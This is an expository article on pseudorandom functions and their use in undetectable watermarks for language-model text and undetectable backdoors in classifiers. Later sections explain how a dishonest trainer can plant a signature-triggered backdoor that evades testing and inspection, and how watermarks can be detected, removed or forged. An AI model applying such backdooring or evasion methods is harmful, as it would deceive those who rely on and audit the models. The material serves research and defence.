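# Pseudorandom functions, undetectable backdoors and undetectable watermarks in machine learning

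## How Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and nobody without the key can distinguish the function from a random one using a realistic amount of computing. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (presented in 1984 and published in full in 1986), Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined pseudorandom functions and showed how to build them from simpler cryptographic parts. Cryptographers now use them to encrypt and authenticate messages.

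Machine learning has since drawn on the same theory. One watermark for text from language models uses a pseudorandom function. A method for planting backdoors in classifiers (hidden flaws that let the holder of a secret choose the classifier's output) uses no pseudorandom function, but it shares the 1984 work's test of success, in that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored classifier from one trained normally. A version based on digital signatures also shares the assumption that one-way functions exist.

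### One-way functions, generators and distinguishers

A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm almost always fails to find any input x′ with f(x′) = f(x). An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, which is roughly the key length and sets how hard an attack must be. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate for a one-way function, since no publicly known method recovers the primes quickly on an ordinary computer.

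A function can be hard to invert without looking random. The RSA encryption function is another candidate one-way function, but anyone who knows its inverses at x and y can multiply them to get its inverse at xy. Goldreich and colleagues point out that a random function has no such regularities. A one-way function therefore needs further work before it can be used in place of a random function.

A pseudorandom generator (PRG) is an efficient deterministic algorithm G that stretches a short random seed s into a longer string G(s) that looks random to every efficient test. Cryptographers define "looks random" precisely with a game. A distinguisher is an efficient algorithm that tries to tell which of two objects it has been given, in this case either G(s) for a random seed s or a truly random string of the same length. It outputs a single bit, and its advantage is the gap between the probabilities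 that it outputs 1 in the two cases.

G is a PRG if every efficient distinguisher has only negligible advantage. A quantity is negligible if it is smaller than the inverse of every polynomial in the security parameter λ, once λ is large enough. For example, 2^-λ is negligible, but 1/λ^100 is not. This definition is convenient because an attack with a negligible chance of success still has a negligible chance after polynomially many attempts. Two objects are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has only negligible advantage between them.

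The restriction to efficient algorithms is essential. If G stretches λ bits to 2λ bits, it can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings. A distinguisher with unlimited time could run G on every seed, check whether any output matched the string it was given, and almost never be wrong. With a 128-bit seed, however, this could take 2^128 runs. The outputs of a PRG are therefore statistically far from random, and the definition requires only that no efficient algorithm can exploit the difference.

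The definition of a pseudorandom function (PRF) changes what the distinguisher receives. Instead of one string, it gets the ability to query a function. Behind the queries sits either F_k, for a random key k, or a function R that someone has drawn uniformly from all functions with the same input and output lengths. The distinguisher D chooses its inputs freely, and each choice may depend on the answers so far. F is a PRF if anyone with the key can evaluate it efficiently and if, for every efficient D,

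|Pr[D outputs 1 when querying F_k] − Pr[D outputs 1 when querying R]|

is negligible. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey written three decades after the original work, stress how much power this gives the attacker, who may probe the function adaptively and need only detect some departure from randomness. Recovering the key is not required.

### A table too large to store

Flipping coins for every entry of a function's table produces a random function, but the table is too large to store when inputs and outputs are 128 bits long. It has 2^128 rows of 128 bits each, or 2^135 bits in all. A one-terabyte disk holds about 2^43 bits, so the table would fill about 2^92 disks.

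A short key cannot specify an arbitrary table either, because 128 bits can select among only 2^128 of the 2^(2^135) possible functions. One could pick 2^128 functions at random and number them. A function drawn from this list would look random to an observer who makes a feasible number of queries. But Goldreich and colleagues note that, with probability 1, no polynomial-time algorithm could compute the functions from their numbers. The problem is to find a small family of functions that look random and are also easy to evaluate.

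It would be too slow to run a PRG on the key, cut the output into 128-bit blocks, and let F(x) be block number x. A PRG has to write its output from left to right, and in polynomial time it can write only polynomially many blocks. Reaching the block for an average input would mean writing about 2^127 blocks, which would take around 5 × 10^21 years at a billion blocks a second. MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography Lecture 4* says that reaching position 2^n takes time 2^n with a generator and about n with a PRF, which amounts to a generator with random access.

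Some generators do allow jumps. One, by Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub, lets the holder of the seed compute a bit exponentially far along the tape without computing the bits before it. But its inventors proved randomness only for a single run of consecutive bits of polynomial length. In 1984, nobody knew whether far-apart bits stay random, so a few bits from the start of the tape and a few from a distant stretch might together have been enough to work out the rest. Goldreich and colleagues set out to get around this open problem.

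Another solution is to answer each new query with the next unused piece of PRG output and keep a list of past answers, so that a repeated query gets the same answer. The list grows with every query. Worse, two parties who want to share the function would have to keep their lists synchronised. With a PRF, they share one short key and need no further communication.

### The binary tree

The construction needs a PRG G that doubles its input, from λ bits to 2λ bits. Call the left half of the output G_0(s) and the right half G_1(s), so that G(s) is G_0(s) followed by G_1(s). To evaluate the function on an n-bit input, start from the key and apply one half or the other for each bit of the input in turn:

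F_k(x_1...x_n) = G_{x_n}(...G_{x_2}(G_{x_1}(k))...)

Evaluating the function means walking down a binary tree of depth n, with the key at the root. A node that holds the string s has two children, G_0(s) on the left and G_1(s) on the right. Each input bit selects a child, 0 for left and 1 for right, and the string at the leaf is the output. The tree has 2^n leaves, but each evaluation computes only the n nodes below the root on one path and then discards them.

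A toy generator with 2-bit seeds shows the mechanics:

| Seed s | G(s) | G_0(s) | G_1(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0111 | 01 | 11 |
| 01 | 1100 | 11 | 00 |
| 10 | 0010 | 00 | 10 |
| 11 | 1001 | 10 | 01 |

Take the key 11 and the input 101. The first input bit is 1, so the walk goes to the right half of G(11), which is 01. The second bit is 0, and the left half of G(01) is 11. The third bit is 1, and the right half of G(11) is again 01. The path reads 11, 01, 11, 01, and so F_11(101) = 01. Doing the same for every input gives the whole function:

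| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 01 | 11 | 00 | 10 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 11 |

The toy example is insecure because only four of the sixteen 4-bit strings appear in the generator's table. A distinguisher that outputs 1 exactly on those four has an advantage of 1 − 4/16 = 3/4. The function is also weak, since the nodes at 00 and 11 both hold the string 00 and so have the same outputs below them, 01 and 11. With 128-bit strings, such collisions are too rare to matter for any feasible number of queries.

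All inputs must have the same length, because the construction is secure only if the distinguisher gets only the strings at the leaves. If the function also accepted the two-bit input 10, it would return 11, the string at an inner node. Anyone could then apply G to that string and compute the outputs for 100 and 101.

The tree is also slow, because each evaluation calls the generator n times in sequence, or 128 times for a 128-bit input. Bogdanov and Rosen therefore treat it as the conceptual solution, and a lot of later research has gone into faster constructions.

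### The proof, level by level

Only the root of the tree, a string of λ bits, is random, and every other node is computed from it. The claim is that no efficient distinguisher can tell the 2^n leaves from independent random strings. The proof uses a hybrid argument, which turns the real function into a random one through a chain of changes, each too small for an efficient distinguisher to detect.

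The hybrid H_i is the function we get by filling every node at level i with an independent random string and computing the levels below with G as usual. The levels above i are not used. H_0 is the real function F_k because its random level is the root, and H_n is a truly random function because its random level is the leaves. In the toy example, H_1 doesn't use the key 11, and the two strings below it are drawn at random instead of computed from it.

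A simulator can run these hybrids without flipping coins for all 2^i nodes on level i. A distinguisher that makes q queries follows at most q paths through the tree, so it reaches at most q nodes on any level. The simulator can draw a node's string the first time a query passes through that node and store it in case another query does too. The distinguisher cannot tell that the other strings have not been drawn.

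The neighbouring hybrids H_i and H_{i+1} differ in how they generate each pair of siblings at level i+1. In H_i, the pair is G(r), where r is the random string at their parent, while in H_{i+1} it is 2λ random bits. Distinguishing the two hybrids therefore means distinguishing PRG outputs from random strings at no more than q places.

We can bound the effect by swapping the pairs one at a time. If D behaves differently before and after the swap of the j-th pair, then we can use D to build a distinguisher against G. The distinguisher receives an unknown string z of 2λ bits and places its two halves at the j-th pair. It fills the earlier pairs with random bits and the later ones with outputs of G on fresh random seeds, then runs D and outputs whatever D outputs. If z came from G, D sees what it would see before the swap, and if z is random, D sees what it would see after it. The substitution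 is valid because D never sees the seed r, and nothing depends on r except the pair that z has replaced. So each swap can change D's behaviour by at most ε, the largest advantage of any distinguisher of comparable running time against G.

Each level needs at most q swaps and there are n levels, so the total advantage against F is at most about qnε. Lynn states the theorem with this loss in *The Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali Construction*. Bogdanov and Rosen get a slightly tighter bound, ((n − 1)q + 1)ε, because the first step involves only the root. By the qnε bound, a distinguisher with advantage δ against the function gives one with advantage at least about δ/(qn) against the generator. If q and n are polynomial in λ and ε is negligible, then qnε is negligible, so F is a PRF.

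"Negligible" has no definite meaning for a fixed key length, so the bound has to be calculated with specific numbers. Suppose ε = 2^-80, with q = 2^30 queries (about a billion) and inputs of n = 2^7 = 128 bits. The bound is then 2^30 × 2^7 × 2^-80 = 2^-43, or roughly one in nine trillion. With 2^60 queries it rises to 2^-13, about one in eight thousand, and from 2^73 queries on it no longer limits the attacker's advantage. These are upper bounds, and known attacks may not reach them. The generator's ε = 2^-80 must also hold against a distinguisher with enough time to run D and simulate the tree, which for a billion queries adds up to 2^37 calls to G.

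The result is useful because designers can analyze a system as if it used a truly random function, then replace that function with a PRF. In message authentication, for example, Alice and Bob share a key k, and Alice attaches the tag F_k(m) to each message m. If F_k were truly random, a forger who had seen any number of other tags could only guess the tag of a new message, with a 2^-128 chance of success for 128-bit tags. With a PRF, the forger's chance rises by at most a negligible amount, because a forger who did noticeably better could be used to distinguish the PRF from a random function. The watermark for language-model text relies on the same substitution.

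### Equivalent primitives and unlearnable functions

The tree turns a PRG into a PRF, and the PRG can itself be built from a one-way function. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in the MIT memo that was the first version of the paper, had to assume that this function was also one-to-one. The 1986 version needed only a function that was one-way in a special sense due to Leonid Levin. Later work, which Bogdanov and Rosen summarise, showed that any one-way function in the ordinary sense suffices.

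The converse implications also hold. Listing the values F_k(1), F_k(2) and so on, until the list is longer than the key, gives a PRG. A length-doubling PRG is a one-way function, because an algorithm that could recover seeds could also distinguish the PRG's outputs from random strings of the same length, which almost never have a seed.

Like PRGs and PRFs, digital signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but not forge new ones. John Rompel proved in 1990 that every one-way function yields such a scheme. Conversely, the step that turns random bits into a pair of keys must be one-way, because otherwise a forger could run it backwards from the public key and obtain a working secret key. The signature-based backdoors and the tree therefore both rely on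 the assumption that one-way functions exist, although neither construction contains the other.

The second consequence is that F_k is hard to learn. Goldreich and colleagues open their paper with a remark by Alan Turing about a small program on a Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and replied with another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next. The paper's theorem makes this kind of challenge precise. A learner queries F_k on inputs of its choice, as many as it has time for, and then picks a new input x to be tested on. It receives F_k(x) and a random string in random order, and has to identify the true value. No efficient learner does noticeably better than a coin flip.

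The proof converts a successful learner into a distinguisher. The distinguisher lets the learner query an unknown function, gives it the exam, and outputs 1 if it passes. When the function is truly random, both strings in the exam are random, so the learner passes with probability exactly 1/2. If it passed noticeably more often with F_k, the distinguisher could tell F_k from a random function, and F_k would not be pseudorandom. Goldreich and colleagues also prove the converse, so a function family is pseudorandom if and only if no efficient learner passes the exam noticeably more than half the time.

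Bogdanov and Rosen observe that a number of random examples proportional to λ contains enough information to predict a PRF with 99% precision. A learner with unlimited time could try all 2^λ possible keys until one fitted the examples, but no efficient learner can predict the function, even if it chooses its own examples. The MIT lecture credits Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant with the general result that if PRFs exist, there are classes of functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn. The theorem shows that a function can be quick to compute and still be impossible to learn efficiently, but it is no reason to think that the functions people usually want to learn are of this kind.

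### Key holders and the P versus NP question

The guarantee of pseudorandomness holds only against observers without the key. Someone who has k can query the unknown function once, compute F_k at the same input and compare the two outputs. They always agree if the function is F_k, and agree with probability 2^-λ if it is random. Bogdanov and Rosen add that, with some choices of generator, the key holder can also find inputs that map to a chosen output, such as all zeros. The guarantee therefore applies to black-box access, where the observer can only submit queries and see the outputs, and not to white-box access, where the observer has the full description of the function, including its key.

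The other gap is that nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P equaled NP, an attacker could break a PRF by collecting a few values, with slightly more bits in total than the key, and searching for a key consistent with all of them. The search would be quick because checking a proposed key is quick. Such a key always exists if the values came from F_k but usually doesn't if they came from a random function, so the search would tell the two apart. Therefore, if PRFs exist, P differs from NP. The same follows if one-way functions exist, because PRFs can be built from them.

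Whether P differs from NP was still an open question at the end of November 2026, according to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Most computer scientists expect that it does, as cryptography requires. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the question. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this problem as having been a "warmup" to P versus NP since the late 1970s. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not establish that one-way functions exist. It would show that some problems are hard in the worst case, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to invert on random inputs.

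A particular candidate can also fail even if the general assumption holds. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. The companies said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which rest on different mathematics. If such a break reached the generator inside a tree, the proof would no longer apply to that tree. The construction works with any length-doubling generator, so the broken one could be replaced with a secure one, if one exists.

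## A watermark in language-model text that only the key holder can detect

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A watermark is a signal hidden in these random choices, which a detector can later use to recognise the text. Some watermarks favour certain tokens, which changes the model's output in a way users could notice. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) avoids this by taking the sampler's random numbers from a pseudorandom function.

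### Undetectability, soundness and completeness

A watermarking scheme consists of three algorithms. The first draws a secret key sk, the second generates watermarked responses to prompts, and the third, the detector, uses the key to decide whether a given text is watermarked. The detector is not given the prompt because, for example, a teacher checking an essay would not normally have it.

To define undetectability, Christ, Gunn and Zamir give a distinguisher D black-box access to two text generators. One is always the original model. The other is either the original model again or the watermarked version, Wat_sk. The scheme is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

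|Pr[D outputs 1 when querying Model and Model] − Pr[D outputs 1 when querying Model and Wat_sk]|

is negligible. The distinguisher chooses its own prompts and may base each one on the responses so far. It can send the same prompt a thousand times, ask for a text that has only one correct form, or paste one response into the next prompt, and none of this may expose the mark.

Undetectability also protects quality. If the watermark made the text worse by any measure that an efficient algorithm can compute, that algorithm would distinguish watermarked text from ordinary text. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) concede that some noticeable changes to a model may be harmless, but argue that without undetectability nobody can verify quality across all the model's uses.

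Soundness requires that the detector flag any text written independently of the key with only negligible probability. Completeness requires that the detector recognise a watermarked response, except with negligible probability, if the response has enough empirical entropy. Empirical entropy is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave this particular output, so a response with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. No undetectable scheme could be complete without the entropy condition, because a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt makes no random choices in which to hide a signal.

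### Secret numbers and scores

Christ, Gunn and Zamir treat the text as a string of bits. GPT-4 had 100,277 tokens in its vocabulary, so 17 bits are enough to give each one a distinct number, and the model's probabilities for the next token determine the probability of each bit given the bits before it. Let p_j(1) be the probability that bit j is 1.

Suppose for now that the generator and the detector share a secret list of numbers u_1, u_2, …, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For bit j, the generator outputs 1 if u_j ≤ p_j(1) and 0 otherwise. This happens with probability p_j(1) for a 1, so a single response has the same distribution as before. But 1s now tend to occur where u_j is small, and 0s where it is large. To test for this correlation, the detector scores bit j as ln(1/u_j) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u_j)) if it is a 0, then adds up the scores.

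Four bits with made-up numbers show the effect:

| j | p_j(1) | u_j | Watermarked bit | Score | Unrelated bit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0 | 1.83 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Total | | | | 6.48 | | 4.02 |

The detector uses the bits and the secret numbers but never the probabilities, which it could not compute without the prompt.

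In unrelated text, u_j is independent of the bit, so the average score per bit is the integral of ln(1/u) from 0 to 1, which equals 1. In watermarked text, a 1 appears exactly when u_j ≤ p, where p is short for p_j(1). The average score is therefore

∫₀ᵖ ln(1/u) du + ∫ₚ¹ ln(1/(1 − u)) du = [p + p ln(1/p)] + [(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − p))] = 1 + ln 2 · H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the bit, meaning its average empirical entropy. For p = 0.5 the entropy is 1 bit and the average score is 1.693. For p = 0.9 the entropy is 0.469 bits and the average is about 1.325. When the model is certain of the next bit, the average is 1, as for unrelated text. Most of the signal at p = 0.9 comes from the rare 0s, which score 3.30 on average, while the 1s score only 1.11.

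### Replacing the list with a pseudorandom function

The shared list is good for one response only. If the generator used it again, the same prompt would produce the same text every time, and two or three queries would give the watermark away. A pseudorandom function can supply fresh numbers without a longer list. Each response needs an identifier r, and the generator computes

u_j = F_sk(r, j)

reading the function's output as a number between 0 and 1.

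The detector also needs r. If r were a counter, the generator would have to keep track of every response it had given, and the detector would have to try every value. A random r would remove the need to keep track, but the generator can't write it into the text without visibly changing the output. Christ, Gunn and Zamir take r from the beginning of the response. The generator samples the first bits with true randomness, as the original model would, and adds up their empirical entropy. When the total reaches the security parameter λ, it sets r to the string of bits so far and generates the rest with F_sk(r, j). If the total never reaches λ, the whole response comes from the ordinary sampler and has no watermark.

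Two responses with the same r would share all their secret numbers, and a distinguisher could find matching continuations where the original model's would vary. The entropy condition makes such a repeat very unlikely. A prefix qualifies as r only if the model had at most a 2^-λ chance of producing it, so the t-th response repeats an earlier r with probability at most (t − 1) · 2^-λ. With λ = 128, the chance of any repetition among 2^40 responses, about a trillion, is at most about 2^-49. This holds for any choice of prompts. A prompt that forces the model to begin in a particular way adds almost nothing to the entropy count, so the generator starts the watermark later.

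The security proof first replaces F_sk with a truly random function. As long as no r repeats, this function returns fresh uniform numbers, and every response has exactly the same distribution as one from the original model. The generator and the detector use F_sk only by evaluating it, so putting F_sk back adds at most a negligible advantage, as with Alice's message tags. The paper cites Goldreich and colleagues for pseudorandom functions, and its scheme needs no assumption beyond the existence of one-way functions.

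Scott Aaronson had already designed a watermark around a pseudorandom function while on leave at OpenAI. He explains in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the function's output replaces some of the model's randomness, leaving a statistical signal for the key holder. His scheme computes a secret number for each candidate token from the key and the last few tokens of the text. According to Christ, Gunn and Zamir, the scheme's outputs are indistinguishable from the model's only if no two of them share a substring of a certain length. When a passage recurs, the scheme computes the same secret numbers for the next token, and a user who chooses the prompts can make passages recur.

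### How much text the detector needs

Nothing in the text marks where r ends, so the detector tries every prefix as r. For each, it computes the score of the n remaining bits and reports a watermark if the score exceeds n + λ√n. Unrelated text scores n on average with a standard deviation of √n, so with λ = 128 the threshold is 128 standard deviations above the average. Christ, Gunn and Zamir bound the probability of a false alarm on L bits by L · (4/5)^λ. For 34,000 bits this bound is about one in 75 million, and the true rate may be much lower.

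A threshold this high requires a lot of text. If every bit is a fair coin flip, the watermark adds an average of 0.693 per bit to the score, so the average score reaches the threshold when 0.693n = 128√n, or n ≈ 34,100. At that length the detector succeeds about half the time, and by 36,000 bits it almost always does. The prefix r takes another 128 bits.

At 17 bits per token, 34,100 bits is about 2,000 tokens, but a model whose bits were all fair coin flips would choose tokens almost uniformly from its vocabulary and write gibberish. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) puts the entropy of realistic text at about one bit per word. With one bit of entropy spread over the 17 bits of each token, the same calculation gives roughly 580,000 tokens, the length of several novels. Giving common tokens shorter codes would reduce this number, as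 would lowering the threshold, though a lower threshold would weaken the guarantees.

An undetectable scheme needs some entropy in the responses it marks. Suppose a scheme marked a substantial share of the responses with at most t bits of empirical entropy. There are at most 2^t such responses, so a distinguisher could query the model with and without the watermark often enough to estimate and compare how frequently each response occurs. This is quite feasible for t = 20, which allows about a million responses. High average entropy is not sufficient. Christ, Gunn and Zamir describe a model that usually ends its response at once and occasionally writes a very long random string. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, yet no sound and undetectable scheme can mark its usual response. Their definition of completeness therefore refers to the entropy of the particular response.

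### Testing for a watermark with queries

Watermarks with weaker guarantees are easier to detect. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) developed statistical tests that need only prompts and responses, and applied them to three families of watermarking schemes.

- Red-Green schemes use the preceding tokens to pick a pseudorandom "green" part of the vocabulary and raise its probability. The test asks the model to choose among a few fruits and checks whether its preference shifts with the tokens just before the choice.
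- Fixed-Sampling schemes draw their random numbers from a key sequence of fixed length, starting at a random position, so the same prompt can produce only as many different responses as there are positions. A thousand queries to a scheme with 256 positions should give about 251 distinct responses, where an ordinary model would give a thousand.
- Cache-Augmented schemes switch the watermark off when a context has occurred recently. The test compares the model's choices with the cache full and with the cache cleared.

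On the open model Mistral 7B, the median p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme without a watermark) were below 0.0005 for the Red-Green schemes, at most 0.000002 for Fixed-Sampling and at most 0.0021 for Cache-Augmented. At the GPT-4o prices of November 2024, the tests would have cost $2.43 for Red-Green, $0.28 for Fixed-Sampling and $0.10 for Cache-Augmented. On the open model Gemma 7B, Gloaguen and colleagues also used the Red-Green test to detect SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google DeepMind had deployed in its Gemini app. They found no evidence of any of these watermarks in the commercial models GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, where every p-value was at least 0.135.

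None of the schemes they tested met the cryptographic definition of undetectability. They did not test the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, which they considered not yet practical, mainly because it generates text slowly. They did test a version of Aaronson's scheme that applies the watermark only when the last few tokens have enough entropy. As they raised the entropy requirement, their test and the key holder's detector both lost power, but their test lost it faster. The success of these tests therefore does not contradict the 2023 proof, and their failure to detect a watermark in a commercial model cannot rule out one that meets the cryptographic definition.

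### Edited and forged text

People may edit a text before anyone checks it, but the detector in the basic scheme needs the response from its beginning. Christ, Gunn and Zamir also give a version that uses each high-entropy block as the identifier for the next, so any sufficiently long and varied passage is enough for detection. The passage must still be intact, because the detector has to reconstruct r exactly to compute the right numbers.

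The same paper proves that users can remove any undetectable watermark if they can query the model and specify how its response begins. The method in the proof is expensive. For an 8,000-token response at GPT-4's 2023 prices, it would have cost $960.36 instead of $0.48. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove more broadly that strong watermarks, defined as those that no efficient attacker can erase without a significant loss of quality, are impossible if attackers can judge the quality of a response and can vary it without making it worse. An attacker does not have to preserve the meaning of an essay, since a different essay that would earn the same grade is good enough. They argue that better models will make both assumptions easier to satisfy. The proof does not rule out weak watermarks, which withstand only a specified set of changes, and later research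 has concentrated on these.

Christ and Gunn built the first undetectable watermark that survives a constant rate of errors, meaning that a fixed fraction of the symbols can change however long the text is. They use a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. For each response, a fresh codeword replaces the sampler's random bits. Each bit of the text is correlated with the matching bit of the codeword, so the detector can treat the text as a damaged copy of the codeword. In theory, the mark can survive random substitutions at any constant rate below one half and random deletions at any constant rate below one.

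The key in this construction is a collection of parity checks, small sets of positions in which a codeword always has an even number of 1s. Errors break some of the checks, but detection only requires that more than half still hold. If random errors flip 10% of the bits, a check on 10 positions holds about 55% of the time, while a check on 100 positions holds 50.00000001% of the time, which is too close to 50% to be useful in practice. The sets must therefore be small, around log n positions for codewords of length n. However, small sets are also easier for an attacker to find. Searching through all of them takes about n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential.

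These codes also require more than a pseudorandom function. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) describes a simple code made of blocks, each containing a random string and the function's value at that string. The detector looks for one undamaged block. This works if the error rate shrinks towards zero as λ grows. At a constant error rate, blocks long enough to avoid repeated strings are too long to survive undamaged. Garg and colleagues prove that no construction can tolerate a constant error rate if it and its security proof use one-way functions, pseudorandom functions or almost any other generic cryptographic tool only through their inputs and outputs. Christ and Gunn rely instead on the more specific assumption that learning parity with noise is hard. This problem is to solve linear equations over bits when a random fraction of the given answers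 are wrong.

An attacker may also have seen earlier watermarked responses or be able to query the detector. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) constructed codes that still work when such an attacker substitutes symbols. They also showed that every robust, undetectable watermark for language models contains a pseudorandom code, because one can ask the model for a random sequence made up of two words and read the response as a codeword.

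In December 2025, Christ, Golowich and colleagues replaced the small parity checks with a construction that has no known n^(log n)-time attack. It relies on a new conjecture that noisy codewords look random after their positions and symbols are secretly shuffled. Their watermark tolerates a constant rate of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the person making them knows the detection key, and it needs only constant entropy per token. But the edit rate it is guaranteed to tolerate is roughly proportional to the seventh power of that entropy, so halving the entropy reduces the rate by a factor of about 128.

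*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives another way to watermark ordinary text, in which many tokens are predictable. The generator draws two candidate tokens from the model and assigns each a bit with a secret hash function. If the bits differ, it outputs the token whose bit matches the codeword; otherwise it picks one of the two at random. A token with at least one bit of empirical entropy then matches the codeword with probability at least 5/8, compared with 1/2 by chance. The scheme works if a constant fraction of the tokens in a long passage have that much entropy. The guarantee covers random substitutions, and extends to deletions only under further assumptions. The 2023 scheme can work with even less entropy per token, but only if large blocks stay unchanged.

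Someone might also use a watermark to blame a company for text its model never wrote. Soundness applies only to text written without any knowledge of the key, and someone who has seen watermarked responses may be able to produce quite different text that the detector still flags. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) address this in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* by hiding in each block of text a digital signature of the block before it. An ordinary signature would fail after a single edit, so they designed one that remains valid only for text close to the signed text. Their scheme is the first undetectable watermark that resists both removal and forgery when the changes are substitutions, and its detector can also recover the original wording of altered text.

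## Backdoors in classifiers that tests and inspection cannot find

A bank that lacks the computers or expertise to train a loan classifier may pay an outside company to do it. The classifier approves or refuses a loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on applications the company has never seen, and it performs well. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest company can pass this test and still build in a secret way to get any application approved by slightly changing it, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

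The paper gives three constructions, one based on digital signatures and the others on problems about lattices and graphs.

### Backdoor and Activate

Let Train be the honest training algorithm, which returns a classifier h with outputs 1 (approve) and −1 (refuse). A backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. The dishonest company runs Backdoor in place of Train and gets a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a fixed small distance of x such that

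h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if h̃ is computationally indistinguishable from h, whether the observer has only black-box query access or white-box access to every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because anyone who has the weights can also run queries. As with the watermark, either kind of undetectability protects quality, since h̃ must be about as accurate as h, and so triggered inputs must be extremely rare among ordinary ones.

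Non-replicability is a separate property that concerns observers who see the backdoor in use. Suppose an observer has the classifier and can obtain triggered versions of as many inputs as it has time to request. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples increase the observer's chance of producing a new triggered input by at most a negligible amount. The definition compares the chances with and without the examples because many classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong, and an observer may be able to find those without help. Even a training method that produced no adversarial examples would not rule out a backdoor, because the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example near every input and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

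### A signature as the trigger

The first construction works with any classifier h and does not need the training data. The company generates a signing key, which it keeps as the backdoor key, and a matching verification key vk, which it builds into the classifier. The new classifier reads each input as a long part w, a single bit y and a string σ of n bits:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y) under vk

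h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To force a decision, the key holder sets y to 0 for approval or 1 for refusal, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, which can be the least significant bits of the input. The input must be large enough to hide these changes. A signature in the widely used Ed25519 scheme has 512 bits, too many to hide in the few numbers on a loan form. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so nobody would notice a change in the lowest bit of 512 of them.

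The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Until a distinguisher submits such an input, it gets the same answers from both, so its advantage is at most the probability that it submits one. A forger who knows only vk could build h̃, let the distinguisher query it, and check each query with vk. The first query that passed would contain a forged signature. No efficient algorithm can forge signatures with more than negligible probability, so the distinguisher's advantage is also negligible. Even someone who has the full description of h̃ cannot find an input on which it differs from h.

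Non-replicability follows similarly. Each triggered example is a signed message, and a secure signature scheme resists forgery even by attackers who have seen signatures on messages of their choice. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist.

A pseudorandom function would also give black-box undetectability. The classifier would contain a secret key k and check whether σ = F_k(w, y), as Bob checks the tags on Alice's messages, and an observer with only black-box access could not forge a valid tag. However, the same key both checks and creates tags, so anyone who read the weights could take k and activate the backdoor on any input. With signatures, the weights contain only the verification key, which cannot be used to sign.

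Someone who reads the weights may still see that a verifier is present. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in their general construction. They show that the verifier of one lattice-based signature scheme fits into a four-layer network that looks more like an ordinary one, but they cannot prove that the verifier is hard to spot. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers and placed the verifier in a separate block beside the network. They claim undetectability only under black-box access.

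### A key hidden in random weights

The second construction is undetectable even under white-box access. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 for networks with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit i, the trainer draws weights g_i from a standard normal distribution and a phase b_i uniformly between 0 and 1, then leaves them fixed. On input x, the unit computes cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)), where ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Training adjusts only the output weights w_i, and the classification is the sign of the weighted sum of the cosines.

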